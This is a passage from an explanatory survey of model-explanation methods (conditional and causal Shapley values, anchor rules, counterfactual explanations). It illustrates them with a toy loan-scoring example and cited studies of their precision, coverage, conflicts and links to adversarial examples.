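In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) reduced this computing time with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a table of examples, it predicts the missing outcomes of new rows without further training. For a model with eight features, and therefore 256 coalitions, the computation took about 4 minutes on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took about 12 hours on an ordinary processor and had a slightly larger error.

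The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured how well the estimated coalition values predicted the model's actual scores. This works because the true conditional averages would have the smallest squared error. By this measure TabPFN was the best method, or tied for best, on three of five datasets, all three with smooth models. It did worse on the wine data, where the model was a random forest, whose score changes in jumps. There the best TabPFN variant had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random-forest regressions and 0.145 for ignoring dependence between features, so TabPFN achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

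The number of coalitions remains an obstacle. With 14 features there are 16,384, and TabPFN needed up to three days to explain 162 predictions.

Most users are likely to see marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal replacement by default, while the shapr package, which grew out of work by Aas and colleagues, offers many conditional estimators. TreeSHAP's other version, which weights branches by their share of the training examples, does not reliably estimate conditional values. Aas and colleagues found that its results were only slightly closer to the conditional values than KernelSHAP's when features were moderately dependent, and further from them when dependence was strong.

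### Adding causes

Neither method shows what would happen if the applicant earned more. Marginal replacement leaves her savings unchanged, even if higher income leads people to save more. Conditional replacement adjusts savings to match income, but it also adjusts income to match savings, as though depositing money would raise her salary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, call this second problem causal reversal.

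*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal diagram of the features. It defines a coalition's value as the expected score if someone set the coalition's features to the applicant's values in the real world and any features these influence changed in response. The attributions therefore depend on why income and savings are equal.

| Why income equals savings | x1 · x2: income, savings | x1²: income, savings |
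|---|---|---|
| A third factor determines both | 0.153, 0.153 | 0.307, 0 |
| Income determines savings | 0.273, 0.033 | 0.307, 0 |
| Savings determine income | 0.033, 0.273 | 0.153, 0.153 |

In the first row, setting one feature does not affect the other, so the results are the same as with marginal replacement. In the second row, setting income to 0.8 also sets savings to 0.8, but setting savings does not change income. The method can also split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. For x1 · x2, income's 0.273 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.153 through the income field and an indirect effect of 0.12 through savings.

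Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, use causal knowledge more simply, by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. With conditional replacement and income as the cause, both formulas give income 0.307 and savings 0.

Sun and colleagues object that this ordering gives a cause no credit for its interaction with its effects. They also object to the causal values above, because computing them still involves cases where savings are 0.8 but income is not at the level that produced them. Their alternative assigns credit to the arrows of the causal diagram rather than to the features, so income's direct influence on the score and its influence through savings count as separate players.

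All these variants require the analyst to know the causal diagram. The analyst cannot infer it from the data here, because income and savings are equal in all three rows of the table. Reversing the arrow also reverses the ranking for x1 · x2.

### Dropping a feature with a small average

Researchers often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that, under marginal replacement, discarding a feature can be unsafe even when its average is exactly zero.

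The reason is that outputs for hybrids can cancel a feature's effect. Suppose the lender uses x1 · x2 + x1²/2 − x2²/2, which again agrees with x1² on every real applicant. Savings then get a marginal attribution of exactly zero for every real applicant, although the formula uses savings. For a hybrid with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.2, the attribution for savings is −0.09, which shows that the formula uses them.

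Dropping savings would do no harm in this case, since they can be inferred from income. In the counterexample of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, dropping the first feature would lose information that affects the model's output. The real inputs form a ring in the plane, so the same value of the second feature can occur with very different values of the first, and the output differs between them. The first feature still gets a SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring, because the researchers chose the outputs off the ring to produce this result.

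They propose explaining the hybrids too. Their extended distribution draws each feature independently from its own distribution, so it covers all combinations of values that occur separately. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this larger set if and only if the model ignores the feature there. Since the set includes all real inputs, a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout it is safe to drop.

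For averages that are small but not zero, they prove a bound. Suppose that the model has d features and scores between 0 and 1, and that a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε when both the explained points and the background come from the extended distribution. Then some function g that does not use the feature satisfies

average of (f(x) − g(x))² < d² · ε, over the extended distribution

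In practice, an analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately and runs KernelSHAP on the result. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP's output even if that output is a poor estimate of the true Shapley values.

The bound is loose. With ten features and an average of 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee a typical error below 0.1, the average would have to be at most 0.0001.

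The bound also averages over the shuffled population, in which real combinations may be rare. If all real applicants lie on the diagonal, they make up a negligible share of that population, and g could be badly wrong for every one of them without violating the bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features, and offer the procedure as a fix for researchers who already rely on average SHAP values.

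## Anchor rules: a region, its precision and its exceptions

Unlike an attribution, a rule lets the refused applicant see which other people it applies to, because anyone can check whether they meet its conditions. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule that the input satisfies and under which the model almost always returns the same label. They wanted to fix a weakness in LIME, their method from two years earlier, whose users can't tell how far from the input a linear explanation still holds. One of the models they explained uses 400 decision trees to predict which loans on a lending website will turn out bad. An anchor for this model predicts a bad loan if the borrower's credit score is at most 649.

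### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a list of conditions on the features. With numerical features, each condition is usually a range, so the rule outlines a box. The method also needs a perturbation distribution D, from which it draws altered copies z of the explained input. D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to copies that satisfy the rule. Two numbers describe the rule:

precision(A) = the probability that z has the same label as x0, with z drawn from D(z|A)

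coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A, with z drawn from D

A rule is an anchor if x0 satisfies it and its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage.

For the lender, let D be the data distribution. As before, the lender refuses everyone with an income up to 0.5 and a share 0.5/u of applicants with a higher income u. Refused applicants with incomes up to 0.8 therefore make up 0.5 + 0.5 · ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.735, of all applicants. Since 0.8 of all applicants have incomes in this range, the rule "income at most 0.8" has a precision of 0.735/0.8, or 0.919. The table gives the same calculation for other rules that predict a refusal.

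| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.847 | 1 |
| Income at most 0.8 | 0.919 | 0.8 |
| Savings at most 0.71 | 0.951 | 0.71 |
| Savings at most 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income at most 0.8 and savings at most 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rule's precision of 0.919 is only 0.072 higher than that of a rule with no conditions, which already reaches 0.847 because the lender refuses most people. If the lender refused 96% of applicants, the empty rule would be precise enough to count as an anchor.

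An anchor's precision also depends on whether its condition is an exact value or a range. Among applicants with an income of exactly 0.8, the refusal rate is 62.5%, well below the overall rate. The condition "income at most 0.8" has a precision above the overall rate because it also includes everyone poorer than she is, so a reader could easily conclude that her income counted against her.

The last two rules in the table tie. Any box that runs from zero income and savings to a point on the approval curve has an area of exactly 0.5. Infinitely many such boxes contain the applicant, all with precision 1. One of them restricts only savings and the others restrict both features, so the definition alone doesn't determine which features appear in the explanation.

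### The search

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method builds a rule one condition at a time. In its simplest form, the search has four steps:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Form candidates by adding one more condition that the explained input satisfies.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by drawing copies that satisfy it and running the model on them.
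4. Keep the most precise candidate. Stop if its precision is high enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 takes most of the time, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and a play pays 1 if the copy keeps the label and 0 otherwise. A procedure called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In every round it draws one copy for the candidate with the highest estimate and one for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. Candidates that are clearly worse therefore use up few model calls. If A* is the most precise candidate, the chosen rule A satisfies

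P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05. Suppose the refused applicant's two candidates are "income at most 0.8" and "savings at most 0.5". Their precisions differ by 0.081, which is less than ε, so the search could pick the income rule without violating the guarantee. That rule's precision is below 0.95, so the search would add the savings condition and end with a coverage of 0.4. It could not then drop the income condition to reach a coverage of 0.5.

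The full method avoids this with a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round instead of one. It extends all of them and returns the anchor with the highest coverage it has found. It also discards any rule that covers less than the best anchor so far, since further conditions can only reduce coverage. With both of the applicant's candidates in the beam, the search finds "savings at most 0.5". *A Sea of Words* (2022) describes a shortcut that the default software takes for text, which is to minimise the number of words in the rule because shorter rules tend to have higher coverage.

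The final guarantee is that anchors "satisfy the precision constraint with high probability", which Ribeiro and colleagues write as

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee involves two probabilities. Precision is the share of altered copies that keep the label, while δ is the allowed chance that random sampling leads one run of the search to accept a rule whose precision is too low. With the paper's settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the rule keeps the label for at least 95% of copies. For "savings at most 0.5", 59 copies would almost be enough to establish this. All of them would be refusals, and a rule with a precision of 0.95 or less would produce 59 refusals in a row less than 5% of the time. KL-LUCB needs somewhat more copies because it checks its intervals repeatedly. For "savings at most 0.71", whose precision barely exceeds the threshold, it would need on the order of 100,000.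 The guarantee doesn't apply to coverage, so an anchor that covers a larger region may exist.

Ribeiro and colleagues generated each explanation in a few seconds to a few minutes. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, report that an explanation can take several hours in some settings, mostly because of sampling. They store general, imprecise rules from earlier explanations and adapt them to similar inputs, so the search doesn't start from the empty rule. For the language model Llama 3 8B, this reduced the number of samples by 87% and made the method 8.74 times as fast.

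### Sufficient conditions and hidden exceptions

An anchor is a sufficient condition for the label, but not always a necessary one. Savings of at most 0.5 lead to a refusal, but the lender also refuses 69% of the people with savings above 0.5, so the applicant can't conclude from the rule that saving slightly more would get her the loan.

When the precision is below 1, it also matters where the exceptions are. All the exceptions to "income at most 0.8" have savings above 0.625, where the lender approves 22% of the people the rule covers. The precision of 0.919 doesn't show this. It would be the same if the lender approved people in this income range only when their savings exceeded 0.919, or if it approved only the 8% of them with the lowest incomes. Under the first policy the applicant would need to save far more than she does, and under the second no amount of saving would help.

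A rule that meets the 0.95 threshold can still mislead her. "Savings at most 0.71" covers people with her income whose savings are between 0.625 and 0.71, and the lender approves all of them. If she followed the rule, she would save more than 0.71 before applying again, although 0.625 is enough. Günther and colleagues prove that a rule without exceptions does not mislead in this way, as a later section explains.

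Precision also depends on the perturbation distribution. If the method draws savings only from 0.5 to 1, the precision of "income at most 0.8" falls from 0.919 to about 0.838, even though the rule and the model are the same.

When features are dependent, the choice of distribution raises the same problem as in the previous section. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule fixed and take the rest of the row from a randomly chosen person. This form of marginal replacement creates hybrids. In the variant where everyone's savings equal their income, the rule "income at least 0.8" predicts approval and has no exceptions among real people. But the lender approves only 44% of the hybrids that combine an income in that range with a random applicant's savings, so a search that sampled this way would reject the rule.

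*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the official implementation for text doesn't use the distribution in the original paper. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted parts of one picture over another and called the result quite unrealistic. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model to produce copies that look more like the training images.

Anchors mostly met their target precision on real data that the search had not seen. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on three datasets (income from census data, repeat offending and loans) with three types of model each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so one person's rule usually applied to few others. Understanding more of the model therefore requires several rules. For the tree model of repeat offending, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the test cases.

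Coverage is lowest for inputs near the decision boundary. In one census example, the model predicted a 0.57 probability that a man earned more than $50,000. His anchor had conditions on nine of his twelve features, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases.

### Rules that hold for every input

The logic-based critics of SHAP have a name for their minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction: abductive explanations. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, states the guarantee as follows. A set of features S is sufficient for the label c of the input v if

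for every input x in the feature space: if xi = vi for all i in S, then the label of x is c

One way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and try to drop each in turn. A logic solver searches for an input that agrees with v on the remaining features but has a different label. If no such input exists, the feature can be dropped. With d features, this takes d calls to the solver, but finding the smallest possible set is harder.

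The same solver can check an anchor, because a single counterexample shows that the rule isn't a guarantee. "Savings at most 0.5" fails the check because of the exception at the highest possible income, mentioned in the section on Shapley values. That exception has probability zero under the data distribution, so the rule's precision is still 1. Adding the condition "income at most 0.99" makes the rule a guarantee but reduces its coverage from 0.5 to 0.495. This can be checked without a solver because the lender's score never falls when income or savings rise. It is enough to check the highest income and savings the rule allows, which give a score of 0.495.

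*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example from a small model that classifies animals. The model labels the pit viper a reptile, and the anchor for that prediction is that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and produces no milk. The toad meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. An explanation guaranteed to have no exceptions needs six conditions, including a tail and the absence of legs.

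They then checked anchors for every distinct input in five datasets, using models made of many small decision trees.

| Dataset | Anchors with at least one counterexample | Average features in the anchor | Average features in a guaranteed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Repeat offending | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (criminal risk) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
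| German Credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The failure rates are high partly because the test is much stricter than the definition of an anchor requires. A rule with a precision of 0.96 is a valid anchor, but it fails the test because it has exceptions. The percentages measure how many rules have at least one exception, not how common the exceptions are. Loans are the outlier, probably because one or two features usually determine the prediction there.

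Many counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur, as Marques-Silva acknowledges. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated the check after excluding inputs that conflict with background knowledge extracted from the data. Anchors were then usually correct in more than 60% of cases, but a large majority of the correct ones contained unnecessary conditions.

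Guaranteeing an explanation makes it longer, as the German Credit figures show, and the solver needs the model in logical form, whereas the anchor search needs only its outputs. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, checking an anchor took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. Turning a faulty anchor into a guaranteed explanation took up to 8 seconds, and finding the shortest one for German Credit took 63 seconds. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) presents a method that computes guaranteed explanations for some simple models faster than the anchor search, which took 1.55 seconds per input. According to Marques-Silva, by 2023 practical methods existed for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, but not for large neural networks.

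For decision trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) accepts some exceptions, as anchors do, but computes the precision from the tree instead of estimating it from samples. In its experiments, anchors were less precise and longer, and they often included features that the tree had not tested for the input being explained. The anchor search was also several orders of magnitude slower.

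### Conflicting anchors

Two anchors that predict different labels can both apply to the same person. Suppose the lender explains an approval with the rule "income at least 0.75 and savings at least 0.7", which has no exceptions, and a refusal with "savings at most 0.71", which has a precision of 0.951. Someone with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.705 satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, because anchors are built to have high precision and their procedure for choosing a set of anchors favours rules with little overlap.

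Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, tested this on the three original datasets, with four types of model each. They generated anchors for all the validation data and used a solver to find pairs of rules that predict different labels but could both apply to the same input. They found such conflicts in all 12 cases. Among pairs with different predictions, the share that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on repeat offending to 9.38% for logistic regression on loans. The number of conflicting pairs ranged from 54 to 3,212.

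Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have fewer conflicts. This fits the data on repeat offending, where the logistic regression was by far the least accurate model and had by far the most conflicts, but in the loan data the neural network had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest share of conflicts.

These figures count pairs of rules, and the number of people affected may be much smaller. Anyone who satisfies two conflicting rules is an exception to at least one of them. If both rules have a precision of 0.95 and each covers 20% of applicants, at most 2% of applicants can satisfy both. The solver also counts a conflict whenever a shared input is possible, even if no real person resembles it. Guaranteed explanations can't conflict because they have no exceptions.

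### Anchors compared with rules from a tree

One can train a decision tree to imitate the model and read each input's rule off the branch it follows, instead of searching for a new rule each time. ReasonX, a tool described in *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), can work this way. The paper compares it with anchors on 100 people from the census data, requiring a confidence of 0.95 from both methods.

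| Method | People who received a rule | Precision | Coverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 0.930 | 0.174 | 2.66 |
| ReasonX, tree of depth 3 | 70% | 0.979 | 0.694 | 2.97 |
| ReasonX, tree of depth 5 | 76% | 0.988 | 0.602 | 4.00 |

The average precision of the anchors was below the required 0.95, possibly because the guarantee applies to the copies that the search draws, and precision on other data can be lower. ReasonX's rules were more precise and covered three to four times as many people. Excluding setup time, ReasonX also took about 0.01 seconds per rule, compared with 0.3 for anchors.

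The averages for ReasonX leave out everyone for whom it found no rule, which makes the comparison with anchors uneven. When State and colleagues raised the required confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 with the shallower tree, average coverage rose from 0.607 to 0.694, although a stricter requirement would normally produce narrower rules. They attribute the increase to the drop in the share of people who received a rule, from 81% to 70%. ReasonX gives no rule to people for whom the tree is too unsure of the model's prediction, while the anchor search returns one for everybody, even if it covers almost no one else.

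## Counterfactual explanations: one point on the other side of the decision

An anchor describes people who get the same decision as the applicant, but she may care more about someone who gets the opposite decision. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different label from the explained point, so the reader can compare the two. For example, the lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with savings of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

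*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method for people affected by automated decisions, who would not need to understand the model to use it. Each explanation gives the features to change, their new values, and what the model would return if only those features changed. Ideally the changes are as small as possible. The preference for small changes follows the philosopher David Lewis, who judged statements about what would have happened by looking at the most similar possible world in which the supposition is true.

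### The search

Training a model means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on fixed data. Wachter and his co-authors' search does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. It looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x0, x′)

Here y′ is the target score, d measures the distance from the explained point, and λ sets the weight on missing the target relative to that distance. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

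Suppose d is the squared straight-line distance and the target is the lender's threshold of 0.5. The best input for the refused applicant scores 0.449 with λ = 1, 0.491 with λ = 10 and 0.499 with λ = 100. The score never quite reaches the threshold because the penalty almost vanishes near the target, so in practice the target should lie slightly beyond the threshold. As λ grows, the best input approaches the nearest approved point, which has an income of 0.857 and savings of 0.584 and is 0.101 away from the applicant.

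### Weak and strong counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues call any input with a different label a weak counterfactual, and the nearest such input a strong one. (Sometimes no input is the nearest. An approved applicant can get arbitrarily close to the lender's curve of refusals without reaching it, because people exactly on the curve get the loan. In such cases they use the point on the boundary.)

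A reader can conclude much more from a strong counterfactual. If the applicant knows only that the lender approves (0.857, 0.584), she knows the label of one point. If she also knows that this is the nearest approved point, she can conclude that the lender refuses everyone within 0.101 of her, a circle that contains 3.2% of all applicants. The gradient led to almost the same conclusion earlier, but only with a bound on how fast the gradient changes. A later section covers the theorem that makes the difference between these two cases precise.

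A weak counterfactual may also include unnecessary changes. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a rejected loan applicant who receives a counterfactual that makes the same changes as the nearest one and also changes her gender. Although the model ignores gender, she would naturally assume it was a cause of the rejection.

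Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search heuristically, so they cannot guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. A search that follows the slope of the objective can stop at a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues run their search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They also suggest showing people several solutions, since one may call for a change that the person can't make.

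More runs don't prove that the search has found the nearest approved point. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large decision tree that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves people with incomes between 0.790 and 0.791 and savings between 0.450 and 0.451. This region is about half as far from the applicant as (0.857, 0.584). But 10,000 random points inside the circle would all miss it about 73% of the time, and the search would then wrongly return (0.857, 0.584) as the nearest approved point.

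Proving that a counterfactual is strong requires showing that no closer point changes the decision. For some models a logic solver can do this, just as it can prove that a rule has no exceptions. A limit on how fast the score changes gives a partial guarantee. The gradient of the lender's original formula is never longer than √2, so the score can't rise from 0.40 to 0.50 within a distance of 0.07, and nobody that close to the applicant gets the loan.

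### How the distance selects the reason

The nearest approved point depends on how the method measures distance and which features it is allowed to change. The lender's formula is the same in every row of this table.

| What the search minimises | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.857 | 0.584 |
| Larger of the two changes | 0.873 | 0.573 |
| Sum of the two changes | 0.8 | 0.625 |
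| Sum, with savings counted double | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Change in savings only | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| Change in income only | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The lender could therefore truthfully blame the refusal on her savings, her income or both. When the search minimizes the sum of changes, it alters only savings if a unit of savings counts at most 1.28 times as much as a unit of income, and only income once a unit of savings counts twice as much.

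Wachter and her co-authors recommend a sum of this kind because minimizing it tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people. If the lender measured these deviations in a population whose savings varied half as much as their incomes, a change in savings would count twice as much as an equal change in income. The stated reason would switch from savings to income, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

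They demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, college grade-point average (GPA) and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score. For one student, described as black in the data, the network predicted a below-average grade. The table shows what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade.

| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
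|---|---|---|---|
| The student's actual data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Sum of squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| The same, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Sum of changes, each divided by the median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first distance mostly changes the GPA, because GPAs cover a much narrower range than test scores, so even a large change in GPA counts as small. It produces a GPA of 5.3, above the usual maximum of 4. The third distance leaves the GPA unchanged and raises the test score.

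All three counterfactuals change the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depends on it. But a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still matter, because a counterfactual shows just one way to change the prediction. In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the network used it.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, object that a single counterfactual is not a full explanation. A customer who learns that he would have got a loan with a salary of $35,000 instead of $32,000 still doesn't know how much each feature contributed to his score, or whether his years of employment matter only at low salaries. Their method, CLEAR, changes one feature at a time in regular steps until the label flips, then fits a regression to inputs between the explained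 point and the boundary.

The regression has to reproduce the changes that flip the label, so CLEAR can report its error in the units of each feature. By this measure, the linear fit for the lender's whole square has an error of 0.075, because it puts the savings the applicant needs at 0.70 instead of 0.625. In five case studies, CLEAR's regressions were on average over 40% more faithful than LIME's. This measure somewhat favours CLEAR, since LIME was not designed to locate the boundary.

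### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle. The methods for finding such inputs closely resemble those for finding counterfactuals. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, shifts every feature by the same amount in whichever direction favours the target label. For the refused applicant, a shift of 0.073 in each feature gives (0.873, 0.573), which is also the point found by minimising the larger of the two changes.

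Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. If the methods can be equivalent, any difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example must lie in something other than the method that generates it.

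Wachter et al. call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences in practice. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, whereas a helpful explanation changes only a few. Attacks also tend to produce images slightly outside the range of real ones, and such images don't describe a possible world.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what their features mean to people. An applicant can understand a change in income, but not a change in thousands of pixel values. Browne and Swift reject the choice of distance and the realism of the input as defining differences, because an unsuitable distance still gives a counterfactual, though a less relevant one, and attackers have fooled models with real objects.

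Freiesleben replies that meaning can't be the defining difference either, because researchers have built attacks on tabular data and understandable counterfactuals for images. He proposes misclassification instead. A classifier that is right about every input has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, since a picture of a 3 can be altered until it really shows a 9. Less importantly, he adds, a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example works even if a closer one exists.

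Freiesleben's criterion fits how people use the words, but it requires a correct label for the altered input. For a loan, this might be whether the person would repay, which nobody can know about a hypothetical applicant. The lender's model approves (0.857, 0.584) whether or not such a person would repay, so its outputs can't show which kind of point this is. His example of an attack is an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The same change could appear in a counterfactual explanation, where it would reveal a flaw in the model.

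### Staying close to real data

For images, the nearest input with a different label is usually an adversarial example. Freiesleben explains that training images from different classes lie far apart, with no training data in most of the space between and around them. The model has to extrapolate there, so a search for the nearest input with a different label is likely to end at a point where the model's output is unreliable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the altered image to look realistic (plausibility), as well as to have a different label and stay close to the original.

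Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test for tabular data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same label, without crossing the model's decision boundary. Refusals surround the small pocket in the lender's tree, so a counterfactual there fails the test unless the pocket contains a correctly classified training example.

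One study measured how often unjustified counterfactuals occur near test cases. It drew random points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training example with another label. Points that the model gave that label counted as unjustified if no chain of small steps connected them to training data. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and model, with the highest figure for a random forest that predicts repeat offending.

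Three existing search methods often avoided unjustified counterfactuals. Where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, the methods still returned justified ones 63% to 100% of the time. On the repeat-offending data they did so at least 94% of the time, so users would receive a bad explanation less often than the large share of vulnerable cases suggests.

A justified counterfactual can still be unlike any real person. In the variant where everyone's savings equal their income, a refused applicant with 0.6 for both has a score of 0.36. If only her savings may change, she needs savings of about 0.834 to be approved. Nobody has that combination, but a path of approved points connects it to real approved applicants, so it counts as justified.

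Some methods keep the search closer to the data. Wachter and his co-authors limit each feature to the range found in the training data, which excludes a GPA of 5.3 but not unrealistic combinations of values. Others use a generative model trained on real examples. Oueslati and colleagues use a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. Each step moves the image towards the target label while keeping it close to the original, and the diffusion model keeps it realistic.

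Restricting the search can hide what the model does outside the searched region. In this variant, the three formulas from the section on missing features produce identical scores for each real applicant, but their nearest counterfactuals for the applicant at (0.6, 0.6) are very different.

| Model | Nearest approved point (approximate) | Distance | Nearest approved point among real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
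| x1 · x2 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.151 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| x1² | (0.707, 0.6) | 0.107 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| x1 · x2 + 10 · (x1 − x2) | (0.607, 0.593) | 0.010 | (0.707, 0.707) |

Under the third formula, a barely noticeable change reverses the decision, much as in an adversarial image. The unrestricted search reveals this weakness, but the restricted search gives the same answer for all three formulas. As with marginal and conditional Shapley values, the unrestricted search is better for learning how the program works, and the restricted search is better for learning which real people it approves.

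*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that aim only for plausibility. They can produce realistic counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to unrealistic ones. If a separate generative model guides the search, the counterfactuals also depend on how good the generative model is.

### Boundary distance and support from data

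Equally accurate models can differ in how easily a small change flips their decisions. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied this with pretrained networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, then searched within a fixed distance of each one for a point that the classifier labels differently. On handwritten digits, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two networks whose accuracy differed by one point.

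Part of this gap could be due to scale, because the search used the same maximum distance for both networks, and a given distance can be a large move in one embedding and a small one in another. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the embeddings fixed and retraining only the classifier from different random starting points. For film reviews embedded with the language model BERT, success rates varied by up to 33 points while accuracy barely changed. For film posters combined with plot summaries, success rates varied by up to 59 points while accuracy changed by two points. A lender that retrained its model could therefore change many people's counterfactuals without noticeably changing the model's accuracy.

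Gemou and colleagues explain the differences with two quantities. The first is the approximate distance to the boundary, which is the gap between the top two labels' scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. For the refused applicant, dividing her shortfall of 0.10 by her gradient's length of 0.943 gives 0.106, close to the true distance of 0.101. The second is local data support, measured by the distance to the 20th-nearest real example with the target label. Boundary distance predicted search success much better than accuracy did, and adding data support improved the predictions further. However, they ran all the searches on embeddings, and a changed embedding need not correspond to any realistic image or text.

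Altmeyer and colleagues try to improve counterfactuals by changing the model's training. Their method generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the model for scoring them as more typical of the target class than real examples. It also uses points from early in each search, before any feature has changed much, as adversarial examples that the model must learn to classify correctly.

They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, four of them artificial. They measured implausibility mainly by the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples with the target label. This distance fell by 59% on one artificial dataset and by about 10% on three of the four real tabular ones. On the fourth, census data on income, the change was not statistically significant. The models also became more resistant to adversarial attacks.

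The method can also make a model rely less on features that people can't change, such as age. When those features were held fixed, the average size of the change needed to flip a decision fell by 66% on one credit dataset, but rose by 18% on another and by 35% on handwritten digits. The search for counterfactuals also failed more often. On the census data it succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 99% after ordinary training. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute such drawbacks to the method removing counterfactuals that need only small changes but are unrealistic. Like robust training, the method produces a different model, so it can't explain the decisions of one already in use.

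### Changing an input and acting in the world

A counterfactual changes some of the model's inputs and leaves the others as they are, but people usually can't change one part of their lives without affecting others. Suppose the refused applicant learns that an income of 1.0 would get her the loan. She pays for a training course that raises her income to 1.0 but lowers her savings from 0.5 to 0.4. Her new score is 1.0 · 0.4 = 0.40, the same as before, so the lender refuses her again.

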